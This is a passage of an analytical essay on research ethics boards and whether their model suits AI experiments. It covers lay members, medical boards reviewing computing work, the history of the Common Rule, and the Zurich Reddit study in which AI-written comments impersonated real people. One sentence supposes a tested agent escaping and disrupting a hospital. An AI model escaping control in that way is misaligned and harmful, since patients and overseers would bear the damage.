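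Boards often seem to find community members by word of mouth. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining the review board of Ochsner, a Louisiana health system, after talking with the physician who headed it, who was also Butcher's own doctor. Butcher had been a research scientist for more than 50 years, had spent 25 years on ethics boards, and had previously submitted studies to Ochsner's board. Someone with that record can probably read a protocol better than most members, but can't easily see it as an outsider would.

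Some boards pay only their community members, for their time or parking. One institution with 220 board members had hired a full-time employee to find, train and keep them, but most community members got little or no orientation. One interviewee remembered being told, "Just do what everyone else is doing". Turnover can be high, and *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees*, a study based on 84 committee chairs, also found that community representatives were especially hard to keep.

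Even highly educated lay members can feel out of place. Klitzman cites Sengupta and Lo's survey of 32 lay members from 11 boards, about 72 percent of whom held advanced degrees. Among them, 88 percent had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, and 78 percent wanted more education. In Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, Sengupta said that a board's culture would change only if its scientists responded differently to lay members.

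Experience at NIH suggests that this is possible. According to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, nonscientists on NIH's own boards said they contributed actively and that other members listened. They still saw their job narrowly. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a survey sent to 28 nonscientists and 135 scientists, nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists who replied said their main duty was the consent form.

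Observations of meetings show a similar pattern. *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) draws on recordings of 17 meetings and interviews with 15 community members. Boards seldom made community members the primary reviewer of a study, and the members were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than their colleagues but more likely to raise confidentiality. When a study had been assigned to someone else, they took a much larger part in the discussion than other members did, and focused on what the consent form told participants. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a nonscientific view of the study more than they represented a community.

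There is less evidence on whether lay members change decisions, and it comes mainly from their colleagues. One chair told Klitzman that the board gave extra weight to community members' opinions when deciding whether to postpone a study or ask for minor revisions. If those members found the consent form unclear, the board would postpone the study. Other interviewees described cases where lay members' input had been very important, but on some boards their participation was a formality.

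Lay members therefore seem most useful when they read documents, such as consent forms, on behalf of the participants who will be given them. Bystanders in a cyber test don't receive consent forms, so lay members of an AI board would need a different task, and would probably need to be told plainly what it was.

### Medical boards and computing research

Computer scientists complain most directly about boards' lack of expertise. For *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues interviewed 24 researchers in security and privacy and read all 1,154 papers from the field's four leading conferences in 2024. Interviewees said that most boards lack the expertise to advise on the more technical designs and usually don't review them in detail.

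One reason may be that review boards rarely see technical studies. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 99 mentioned approval by a review board, compared with only 52 of the other 1,038. A board that rarely sees technical studies has little chance to learn how to judge them and little reason to recruit someone who can.

These interviews record what researchers think of their reviewers, and Sri Ramulu and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their own professional network. The interviewees did not put all the blame on boards. One had seen colleagues give a board as little information as possible to get an easy approval. Another said that boards sometimes asked for things the researchers hadn't considered, which pushed them to think harder about ethics.

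*Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (Amin, Athar and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 of the 26 researchers in one European group. The group studies the internet by observing traffic or by sending out large numbers of probes to see what responds. One researcher recalled a board, created for a medical faculty, that had no computer specialist: "they have no idea what we were talking about". Another said that reviewers are mostly doctors, who ask whether anybody will die and are satisfied if the answer is no.

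Internet scans can do damage that a doctor would be unlikely to anticipate. One interviewee's team sent probes to a million addresses that all turned out to lie behind a single misconfigured router. The probes overwhelmed the router, and nobody could connect to it. In another case, a doctoral student's first scan briefly cut off the whole institute's internet connection. The researchers hadn't expected these failures either, despite having plenty of technical knowledge.

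An interviewee also described a well-known censorship study that used ordinary people's browsers to test access to blocked websites. According to the interviewee, the board looked for the sort of distress that a psychology experiment might cause, found none, and saw no problem. But some of those people may have lived in countries that severely punish visits to banned sites. The members could have seen the danger without knowing much about networking, but they needed to know that the experiment would make a stranger's computer request a banned page and what might happen to that person as a result.

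A different failure occurred when security researchers tested whether they could slip vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, the open-source core of a widely used operating system, without the developers' consent. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recount that the team did not realize at first that it was experimenting on people. During peer review, the conference's reviewers told the team to consult its IRB, which decided that this was not human-subjects research. The conference accepted the paper, but the team withdrew it after widespread criticism. The peer reviewers had seen that something might be wrong, but the board answered only the legal question of whether it had to review the study. It's not clear that anyone properly weighed the harm to the developers before the experiment. A computer scientist on the board might have described the work better, but the board could still have reached the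 same answer under the definition of a human subject.

Medical AI should suit hospital boards better, since they at least know the patients and the setting. In *Governing AI-Driven Health Research*, Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues examined whether IRBs are a good model for overseeing this work and recommended changes. One proposal, which Friesen explained in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, was to base review on a project's risk and uncertainty instead of whether it counts as "research". Boards can't make that change themselves, because it would require new regulations.

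Hospital boards also have trouble getting the facts. Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, told Relias Media that the risks of a commercial AI tool may be hidden in a "black box", and that neither researchers nor board members may know the right questions to ask. The tool's maker may not volunteer the answers. Donella Comeau, vice chair of the IRB at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, said at a conference that boards often don't get complete disclosures, partly because companies want to protect proprietary information (Report on Research Compliance, 2024). Expertise can't make up for facts that an applicant withholds, although an expert is more likely to notice that something is missing.

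### Three kinds of knowledge

These cases suggest that "expertise" is too broad a word for what boards lack. A board needs to know how an experiment works, how it could fail, and who would bear the harm. Different people tend to know each of these.

The researchers usually know best how the experiment works. If they are honest and can write clearly, they can teach the board enough to follow the plan, and an independent specialist can check their account. For an AI test, the account would include the agent's tools and instructions and which safeguards are off.

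Knowing how an experiment could fail depends more on experience. The people who ran the scans understood their software, but a network operator who had dealt with badly configured routers might have predicted the trouble. People who investigate accidents or run large systems would also have been more likely to ask who had checked the connection in Anthropic's cyber tests.

Understanding who would be harmed requires knowing about other people's lives and work. A person who has lived under censorship knows what can happen to someone with a record of visiting a banned website. An open-source maintainer knows how much effort it takes to check a stranger's code, and what depends on getting it right. Neither needs to understand the whole experiment, but somebody has to explain the relevant part to them accurately.

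### What boards have tried

The usual remedy is to ask a nonvoting consultant. Jackson suggested recruiting computer scientists on campus to help with individual studies. They could explain how an experiment works at little cost. But a board has to recognize that it needs help before it can ask, and according to the interviewee, the board in the censorship case thought it fully understood the study.

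Cornell University avoids part of this problem by having its chief information security officer regularly attend IRB meetings, along with a liaison to the university's lawyers. Vanessa McCaffery, an IRB administrator there, told the conference that their attendance was "really critical". A security officer's job involves anticipating failures, so one who attends regularly can object to a study that nobody else found worrying. But both attendees work for the university. According to Report on Research Compliance, McCaffery said they attend partly to help avoid legal trouble for participants or the institution, which is different from speaking for outsiders.

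The University of Oxford's central ethics committee helped organize a half-day workshop in March 2024 for researchers and committee members. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, report that the participants considered the existing principles and committees a good basis for reviewing AI. They recommended adding a specialist advisory panel with members from computer science, mathematics, social science, law and philosophy. They also proposed training for committee members, a register of AI studies, and a trial of "rolling review" for projects likely to change significantly after approval.

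Some participants also worried that a committee unfamiliar with AI might treat every project that used it as high-risk, even one that only used a model to turn research findings into art. Specialists could therefore speed up harmless studies as well as catch dangerous ones. Kerasidou and colleagues had no results to report, because Oxford was still setting up the panel and the register and considering the training when they wrote. The participants found it hard to say how a committee should assess AI's wider effects on society, and suggested that funders and other bodies might be better placed to do so.

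Security conferences have gone further and created ethics committees made up of researchers from the field. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the Linux paper, introduced one in 2023. Its members know the methods, but they review papers during peer review, after the research is done. One researcher interviewed by Amin and colleagues pointed out that the harm has already happened by then. A committee like this can therefore only discourage other teams from trying something similar.

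### Would more experts help?

Experts may share the blind spots of their field. The Linux team were security researchers, and a leading security conference accepted their paper. Amin and colleagues found that researchers rely heavily on their supervisors for ethical advice, and warned of an "ethical monoculture" in which everyone in a group adopts one leader's opinions. A board member who learned from the same supervisors as the applicant would add little independence.

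Experts can also find it awkward to oppose their colleagues. In *From anonymity to "open doors"*, another article by Klitzman, an interviewee describes a scientist new to a board who was appalled by a colleague's badly planned study but would not approach the colleague outside the meeting. The board "just kind of limped along with it". Frontier AI is a small field in which people often change employers, so a reviewer may be judging the work of a former colleague or a future boss.

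A further objection is that deciding how much risk is acceptable isn't a technical skill. An engineer may be able to estimate the chance that an agent will escape and disrupt a hospital, but that doesn't qualify them to decide whether the findings are worth that chance, especially since the hospital's patients would be the ones harmed by a mistake. One of the internet researchers preferred that someone else weigh risk against benefit, because their own interest in the topic would probably bias their judgment. Another doubted that a board could judge risks that specialists found hard to assess.

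These are good reasons not to fill a board with specialists, but they don't show that a board can manage without them. Members can't decide whether a risk is acceptable if they have misunderstood what the experiment will do. If only the applicant can explain it, members have to rely on someone who wants approval. At least one specialist without a stake in the study should therefore check the explanation, even if a broader group makes the final judgment. Some of the researchers Amin and colleagues interviewed also suggested panels that mix ethicists with technical experts.

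Finding people who understand the possible victims may be harder than finding engineers. A chair told Klitzman that one board had relied on an American Indian adviser for a study in Indian country, then learned that being American Indian did not mean knowing anything about research there. Communities can also be divided, so a willing representative may speak for only some of their members. The third parties in an AI experiment are even harder to represent, because they may have nothing in common except that an agent could reach their computers.

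## What happened when ethics review spread to the social sciences?

American ethics committees first reviewed medical experiments, but by the late 1990s they also claimed authority over oral history, folklore and journalism. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag, 2009) uses federal archives to trace this expansion, and Schrag's book *Ethical Imperialism*, published a year later, gives a longer history. Schrag concluded that regulators did think about the social sciences, "just not very hard". The American definition of what needed review proved much easier to widen than to narrow, and anyone who sets up a review board for AI experiments will also have to define what it covers.

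### Rules written for hospitals

When the Public Health Service first required committee review in February 1966, it told reviewers to consider a study's potential medical benefits. It did not say whether the requirement applied to the psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists whom NIH also funded. Dael Wolfle, one of the advisers behind the policy, later wrote that the advisers had certainly not meant it to cover research based on surveys, questionnaires or records. James Shannon, who ran NIH, disagreed. He thought behavioral scientists who asked insecure people about their sex lives caused more trouble than scientists with needles.

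In June 1966 NIH consulted a group of social scientists. They accepted that research could invade privacy or cause psychological harm, but many had serious reservations about the review requirement. According to the sociologist Gresham Sykes, they worried that some institutions would interpret it too strictly, that committees drawn from many fields could not judge specialized work, and that rival groups of professors would use review against each other. They also worried that committees would approve studies without real scrutiny. Another group suggested national panels of experts instead of local committees. The Public Health Service still extended the requirement to the behavioral and social sciences that December.

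Congress had not asked for ethics review to cover the social sciences. After the Tuskegee scandal, senators worried about practices such as psychosurgery, organ transplants and behavior modification in prisons, and the National Research Act of 1974 referred to "biomedical and behavioral research". The health department's regulations, published a few weeks earlier, could also cover social research. Officials had rushed them out because they feared Congress would give the job of regulating research to a new agency. Charles McCarthy, who worked on the policy at NIH and later ran the office in charge of it, admitted that the result was "a set of flawed regulations". Another official recalled that the department had planned to negotiate later for rules suited to every kind of research, but never did.

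The national commission set up under the 1974 law had a chance to correct this. Every sociologist who testified at its 1977 hearings either had reservations about review or opposed it. The commission's survey of 2,039 projects also provided evidence that harm was rare. Only three projects reported a breach of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed somebody, and four of the 729 behavioral projects reported harmful effects. Some harm may have gone unreported, but the survey gave little reason to extend review. The staff sociologist pointed out that the commission had not looked closely at much of the research it proposed to cover.

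It nevertheless recommended the broad definitions of "research" and "human subject" on which the Common Rule is based. *Regulated Research*, a review of Schrag's book that the American Association of University Professors published, describes the new scope as "all surveys, all fieldwork, even conversations".

### The exemptions of 1981 and how they eroded

In 1975 the IRB at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told a part-time assistant professor not to interview Boston activists who were breaking the law in their campaign against school busing. The board worried that someone might use the interviews against the activists. That is a natural concern for a committee charged with protecting research subjects, but it would rule out much research on political violence, corruption and crime. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, was outraged that the university would block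 research on such an important topic, and came to see the federal rules as an attack on free speech.

Pool led the opposition when the department published draft regulations in August 1979. Hundreds of scholars protested, including Antonin Scalia, the future Supreme Court justice. Scalia was then a law professor who sat on an IRB, and he was "disturbed by the authority" that the board had over harmless research. Pool's main ally, Edward Pattullo, chaired Harvard's IRB and supported review of some nonmedical studies. He proposed that research on legally competent people should need no prior review unless it involved deceit, intrusion on their person, or withholding resources they needed or were used to having. Pattullo acknowledged that other social research had left people feeling humiliated or outraged, but he argued that a free society accepted that risk from social scientists as it did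 from journalists.

Twelve scholarly and education associations endorsed the formula, but the department chose a list of exemptions instead. Under the 1981 regulations, a survey or interview study needed review only if its records identified the respondents, disclosure could damage them legally, financially or professionally, and the questions concerned sensitive behavior such as drug use. The department also limited mandatory review to research it funded. The American Sociological Association told its members to "take heart". Pool was glad of the exemptions but expected universities to apply the rules to unfunded research anyway.

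Pool was right. Within months, McCarthy announced that the federal office would distribute model agreements encouraging universities to hold all their research to federal standards, and by 1985 Pattullo estimated that most universities had signed one. McCarthy then chaired the committee of federal employees that prepared the Common Rule. The committee deleted the condition about sensitive behavior, so a study now required review if it met just two conditions, and added damage to "reputation" to the harms that counted. It held no public hearings and made no special effort to reach social scientists. Pool had died in 1984, and nobody had taken over his campaign.

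In 1995 the federal office advised that researchers should not decide for themselves whether their work was exempt. A scholar with an exempt project then had to ask the IRB or another official to confirm the exemption. Schrag found that the office had presented no evidence that researchers were commonly misusing the exemptions.

### Why universities reviewed more than they had to

Universities often went beyond what the law required, so the law alone does not explain the growth of ethics review. They had three reasons, and each strengthened the others.

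The definition of research was vague, so somebody in the university had to decide whether a historian recording a retired steelworker's memories was contributing to "generalizable knowledge".

A university could lose research money if it wrongly let a project skip review. In 1999 federal officials suspended research on people at Duke University's medical center over failings in its oversight, and in 2001 they suspended most such research at Johns Hopkins after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. Neither case involved interviews, but an administrator unsure whether a historian's project needed review might still decide that saving the historian some paperwork wasn't worth risking the medical school's grants.

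Universities risked very little by reviewing too much. In the 1960s the Surgeon General promised only to "express to the grantee our concerns" if an institution stopped harmless research. The burden of unnecessary reviews fell on scholars, who could lose their funding, a promotion or a degree if they ignored the board.

Schrag puts more of the blame on federal health officials, who sincerely wanted to protect privacy but were reluctant to give up authority. The two explanations are compatible, because officials kept the scope of the rules broad and unclear, and universities had good reason to comply cautiously.

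Review can also spread without a legal requirement. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) explains that Austrian law strictly regulates ethics review of biomedical research but does not require it for social science. Journals and funders often ask for proof of review anyway, so Austrian social scientists without access to a committee can find it hard to publish in leading journals or join international projects. Grohmann, who heads a research ethics committee in Vienna, opened it to researchers from other institutions and found that it quickly became popular. Some researchers evidently want review, though this may be partly because they need proof of it.

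### What the AAUP objected to, and what changed in 2018

In 2006, an AAUP subcommittee collected examples of ethics review fitting social research poorly. One board told a linguist studying a people without a written language to have them read and sign a consent form, a procedure from medicine that could not work there. Another stopped a white doctoral student from interviewing Black doctoral students about their career expectations, because the interviews might be traumatic for them. That board was guessing about the feelings of adults who could have declined to be interviewed.

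The subcommittee complained that the rules ignored academic freedom and the harm to the public when boards delay or block research. It proposed exempting all research on autonomous adults that consisted only of surveys, interviews or observation in public places, without requiring an IRB to confirm the exemption. This was close to what Pool and Pattullo thought they had won in 1981.

Examples like these show that boards can make bad decisions, but not how often they do. The evidence that review helps in these fields is no better. In 1980 McCarthy argued that there were few documented abuses in social research because the policy was working, but there would also be few if there had never been much abuse to prevent. A 1978 survey of sociologists found that interference by boards was far more common than harm to subjects.

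The 2018 revision of the Common Rule gave historians most of what they wanted. It excludes journalism, oral history, biography and similar work from its definition of "research" when the work focuses directly on the specific people about whom information is collected. A historian can now record the steelworker's life story without federally required review, but a sociologist who asks him the same questions to learn about factory closures in general may still need an exemption. The distinction depends on how the scholar intends to use the answers, and very little on the risk to the steelworker. Universities can still review oral history under their own policies.

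### Deception at Yale, in St. Louis and on Facebook

The critics have a weaker case when researchers deceive people. At Yale in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of learning and instructed them to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the other person was acting. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to the highest level, though many were sweating and trembling. They had agreed to take part in an experiment, but because they were deceived, they could not have agreed to find out that they would hurt a stranger on command. Expert reviewers might not have anticipated this, because psychiatrists Milgram consulted expected almost nobody to go that far.

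Laud Humphreys, a sociologist in St. Louis, studied men who had sex with each other in public restrooms. For the research that became *Tearoom Trade* (1970), he acted as their lookout, noted their license plates, and traced their addresses. About a year later, he disguised himself and interviewed many of them at home, pretending to conduct a health survey. Sex between men was a crime, and the men could have lost their jobs and families if exposed. Humphreys kept their names secret, and his work helped to correct prejudices about them, but he gave them no chance to decide whether the research was worth the risk.

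In 1983 McCarthy cited Humphreys' deception as one of the scandals that had prompted concern about social research, but Schrag found no mention of it in the memos McCarthy wrote while helping to draft the regulations. Pattullo's formula would have kept such deception under review anyway, so the scandal was no reason to reject it.

The Facebook study went without IRB review because the work was split between a company and a university. For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones, to see whether this changed the mood of what they wrote. The effect was tiny, but the experiment involved about 689,000 people, and Facebook had not asked their permission. When Facebook published the results with academic coauthors in 2014, Cornell University explained that its IRB had not considered review necessary because Facebook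 had run the experiment and Cornell's researcher had seen only the results, not any individual user's data. The Common Rule did not apply to Facebook either, because the company had paid for the research itself. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

Cornell's board probably applied the rule correctly. The board asked whether Cornell's own employee was doing research on human subjects, and the answer did not depend on what Facebook was doing to its users. A university that helps design or interpret an AI company's experiment could reach the same conclusion today.

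### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these discussions. The invented commenters included a rape survivor, a trauma counselor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers read each comment before posting it to check that it was not harmful. They reported that the AI was three to six times as successful as humans at changing people's minds, although Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticizes the study for not controlling for other bots or deleted posts.

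The team used a second model to guess each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt, which said the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although they had done neither.

In April 2024, before the study began, a researcher then employed at Zurich submitted it to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. It was one of four tests submitted, and the only one that used AI bots. The researchers planned for the AI to make arguments based on values. The committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. This was good advice, but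 the researchers could not have followed the last part and still run the experiment, because the forum banned undisclosed AI comments.

The researchers ran the study anyway, and the University of Zurich said that the committee's assessments were recommendations and "not legally binding". The committee's rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), allow it to attach conditions to a favorable opinion but do not provide for stopping a study if the researchers ignore them. An American IRB could have refused approval or suspended the work, at least if the research fell under its authority.

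According to the moderators' announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the researchers also switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the committee. The committee's rules said that applicants "should" submit an amendment when a change meant they could no longer clearly answer "no" to one of the questions on an ethics checklist. That left the researchers to decide whether their new method raised an ethical problem. The team had also mentioned a provision for group applications, which let researchers apply before working out the details of every study.

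By the time the experiment started, it was unclear who was responsible for it. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and that none of its researchers or students were working on the project when it ran, so responsibility lay with the researchers themselves. Yet the moderators said the committee's chair had told them that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The canton's data protection commissioner was considering an investigation but did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

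### Who could have spoken for the forum?

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it was over. The moderators filed a complaint, and the university replied that the risks were minimal and the findings important enough to publish. The moderators informed the forum's members in April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen in a post on social media. Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell lab that studies online communities, thought it had damaged the forum because members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The researchers eventually apologized and decided not to publish.

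A committee could easily miss the harm Gilbert described. It affects people who never replied to an AI comment, and individual consent forms would not have prevented it. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst compares the forum to a school, where researchers have to ask the administration before they approach anyone. Hurst would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, explain the study fully to participants afterwards, and let them withdraw their data. But Hurst admitted that a committee might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist.

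The moderators say they would have refused. Letting a community refuse is reasonable when researchers want to deceive its members, but it would be a bad general rule. The activists in Boston might not have allowed research on their movement either, and a company could write terms of service that forbid anyone to study its product. Committees would need to distinguish entering a community under false pretenses from studying it in ways its leaders dislike.

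The researchers argued that disclosure would have made their study impossible and that the topic was too important not to study. There were other ways to study it. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 participants, some of whom used a custom-built chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion on an economic policy. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The experiment still used covert persuasion, but it did not put fake people in somebody else's forum. It can't show how AI performs among strangers who believe they are talking to humans, which is what the Zurich team wanted to know.

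The university promised a stricter review process and said the committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments. The committee's published instructions from September 2025 do not reflect this. *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the University of Zurich committee's guide for applicants, still allows group applications for up to four years with details left open, and still relies on researchers to notice when a change needs another review. The guide does require researchers to tell participants about any deception as soon as data collection ends. But neither it nor the university's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025) mentions moderators or online communities, even though the tips tell researchers to get a company's official permission before using its name in a deceptive advertisement. The committee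 may have changed its practice without writing it down, but an applicant who read only these documents would not know to contact a forum.

### Drawing the boundary by what researchers do

Pattullo's formula would have sorted most of these cases better than the actual rules did. The Boston interviews would have gone ahead without review, while the studies by Milgram, Humphreys and the Zurich team would have needed it because they involved deceit. Facebook's study is less clear, since the company hid the experiment but did not tell its users anything false. The formula works fairly well because it is based on what researchers do to people, regardless of their field or funder.

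Pattullo and Pool knew what interviews and surveys involved, and their rule for which research needed review suited that kind of work. It concerns only the people a researcher sets out to study, so it would not have covered the AI tests that went wrong in 2026. The health officials who wrote the regulations knew medicine. Each group saw the dangers and burdens in its own kind of work. At Zurich, the committee's rules reserved most seats for the faculty's professors and required one outsider, who could come from elsewhere in the same university. The rules did not require anyone to represent the people who ran the forum.

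If AI researchers alone define what an AI board reviews, they may likewise leave out harm to people they never deal with. A very broad definition would not solve this, because administrators afraid of missing something would probably send the board many harmless studies. Researchers in the United States complained about such unnecessary reviews for decades, but universities had far more to fear from missing a danger than from reviewing a harmless study.

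## How long does review take, and what does the delay buy?

An ethics committee usually takes between a few weeks and three months to review a study at one institution. Review has taken far longer for studies at many hospitals, because each hospital's committee reviewed the same plan separately. Critics argue that such delays have caused thousands of deaths. Defenders answer that review prevents abuses, but almost nobody has measured how many it prevents. A review board for AI would also face models that improve noticeably during the review.

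### Weeks at one hospital, most of a year at 43

Some American institutions publish their boards' approval times. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025) also gives median times from the main accreditor of research ethics programs. Full review takes longer than the accreditor's median in most months at UT Southwestern, a medical center in Dallas, and much longer at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, according to its *Q1 January to March 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025).

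| Median days from submission to decision | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditor's benchmark | 42 | 18 | 10 |
| Indiana University, three quarters of 2024–25 | 14 to 39 | 17 to 22.5 | 9 to 13 |
| UT Southwestern, monthly, December 2023 to December 2024 | 38 to 85 | 24 to 51 | 9 to 25 |
| Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, early 2025 | 71 | 47 | not listed |

Researchers with exempt studies wait a week or more for confirmation that they may proceed. Expedited review can take longer than full-board review. At Mount Sinai in 2024, the median review took 62 days for expedited studies and 59 for full-board studies, according to the school's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report*. The University of Michigan (2026) reports that expedited review at its board for health and behavioral sciences took about 33 days in fiscal 2025, up from 17 in 2021.

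Committees aren't responsible for all of this time. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) cites an average of 77 days in New South Wales in 2012. The committees had the applications for 45 of those days and the researchers for the other 32, presumably to make changes. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports that in the improvement study that 14 American hospitals approved without changes, local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit the plan and the boards took 14 to approve it. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses. The three slowest committees took a median of 57 days and the rest 28.5, and the study linked slow approval to high workload, among other factors.

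The longest reported delays come from studies at many sites. Green and colleagues sought approval for one ordinary study at 43 Veterans Affairs clinics, which disagreed about its risk. Approval took a median of 286 days, ranging from 52 days at the fastest site to 798 at the slowest. The team spent about 4,680 staff hours on the process, or nearly 110 per clinic.

*The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes another case, in which nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages during the review of one study. The study's essential procedures did not change substantially, and the article concludes that the review had no discernible effect on the protection of participants. No participants were harmed, but harm is rare in observational research.

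Such cases don't show that review is slow everywhere. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) examined the published evidence and found good support for the complaint only in research at several centers, where review by many local boards was likely to be burdensome.

### One board for many sites

One remedy for slow review of multisite studies is to let a single board decide for every site. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) argued for this in cancer research. It quoted federal inspectors who had found that boards had to "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise", so the proposal was meant to improve review as well as reduce the amount of it. NIH has required a single board for most of the multisite studies it funds since 2018, and a similar requirement in the Common Rule took effect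 in 2020.

The best-known result comes from INVESTED, a trial of two flu vaccines in heart patients that tried out the arrangement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that sites that handed over their review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days for the other sites. They also had higher initial costs and more paperwork because the process was new to them, and some still did parts of a local review. This is one trial, and the sites that handed over their review weren't chosen at random.

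Local offices can use up much of the time that a single board saves. At Mount Sinai in early 2025, studies that relied on an outside board took a median of 102 days to receive their final letter, a month longer than those that went to the school's own full board. The outside studies may have been more complicated, but handing over the ethical decision doesn't seem to remove the contracts, staff checks and local forms. In Britain, *Why are organisational approvals needed for low-risk staff studies in the UK?* describes a survey of health workers that took a median of 147.5 days from first contact with a hospital trust to the first participant. One of the longest waits was for the trusts to assess whether they had the capacity to take part.

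### The Michigan checklist

A dispute over whether a project counts as research can stop it. In 2004, Peter Pronovost, a physician at Johns Hopkins, led a project called Keystone, in which more than 100 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, began using a checklist for inserting catheters into large veins. Doctors had to wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with a particular antiseptic, avoid the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. Within three months of starting to use the checklist, the median rate of bloodstream infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero. Pronovost published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2006.

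The IRB at Johns Hopkins had decided that Keystone did not need its review. In 2007, after a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) said that the team was doing research on human subjects because it was collecting data to test whether the checklist worked. OHRP said a board should have reviewed the plan and considered whether consent was necessary. The team stopped collecting data. The surgeon Atul Gawande attacked the decision in the *New York Times* that December. In February 2008, OHRP announced that hospitals could keep using the checklist without review, and that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review with consent waived.

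The physician and lawyer Whitney cites the delay to the Keystone checklist study as one that might have done great harm if it had continued. It lasted only months, so the case is better evidence that the line between research and ordinary care was badly drawn than that the delay caused many deaths. Any hospital could adopt the checklist as ordinary care, but a team that wanted to study whether it worked needed a review board's approval. An AI rule that covered tests but not everyday use would have the same defect. A company could let an unreleased agent work on its own network without permission, but would need permission to measure whether the agent was dangerous.

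### Counting the lives lost to delay

In a 2011 article in the *Journal of Internal Medicine*, Whitney and Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, proposed a way to estimate how many deaths such delays cause. They objected that regulators rarely compare costs with benefits and wrote that "regulation that does more harm than good is itself unethical" (quoted in BioEdge). Their basic calculation multiplies the length of the delay by the number of patients a year who would have received the treatment and by the share of them whose lives it would have saved.

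Their main example is ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments that reported its results in 1988. Hunter, who criticizes the argument, gives their estimate of the lives lost to the delay as 6,538. In ISIS-2, 13.2 percent of patients who got neither aspirin nor the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 8.0 percent of those who got both, so the two drugs together saved about 52 lives per 1,000 patients. By a simplified calculation, for 6,538 people to have died from the delay, roughly 126,000 patients must have missed both drugs (6,538 ÷ 0.052). If the delay lasted six months, about 250,000 patients a year would have had to start the treatment because of this trial.

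Even if doctors take years to adopt a new treatment, delaying every step of that uptake by six months still loses half a year of treatment at the level they eventually reach. The loss is smaller only if something other than the trial determined when doctors changed their practice. An Italian trial had already reported in 1986 that streptokinase saved lives, and some patients were getting one or both drugs before ISIS-2 finished, so the estimate should be lower.

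Whitney attributes the lost lives to "consent-related delays", meaning that the rules for obtaining patients' consent slowed the trial. Just as many patients would have died if a committee had answered in a day but required the same consent procedure. The estimate is therefore evidence about what boards require, and it can't show that shortening a 60-day review to 30 days would save anyone. A shorter review may not start a trial sooner if the researchers are still waiting for contracts or drug supplies.

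ISIS-2 was also an exceptional success, since most trials don't produce a treatment that saves 52 lives per 1,000 patients with a common disease. If a new trial has a 1 percent chance of doing as well, the same delay would cause about 65 deaths in expectation. That is still serious, and with more than 21,000 registered clinical studies recruiting in the United States in October 2022, the deaths from delaying even rare successes could add up. But multiplying the ISIS-2 figure by the number of delayed studies would greatly exaggerate the total.

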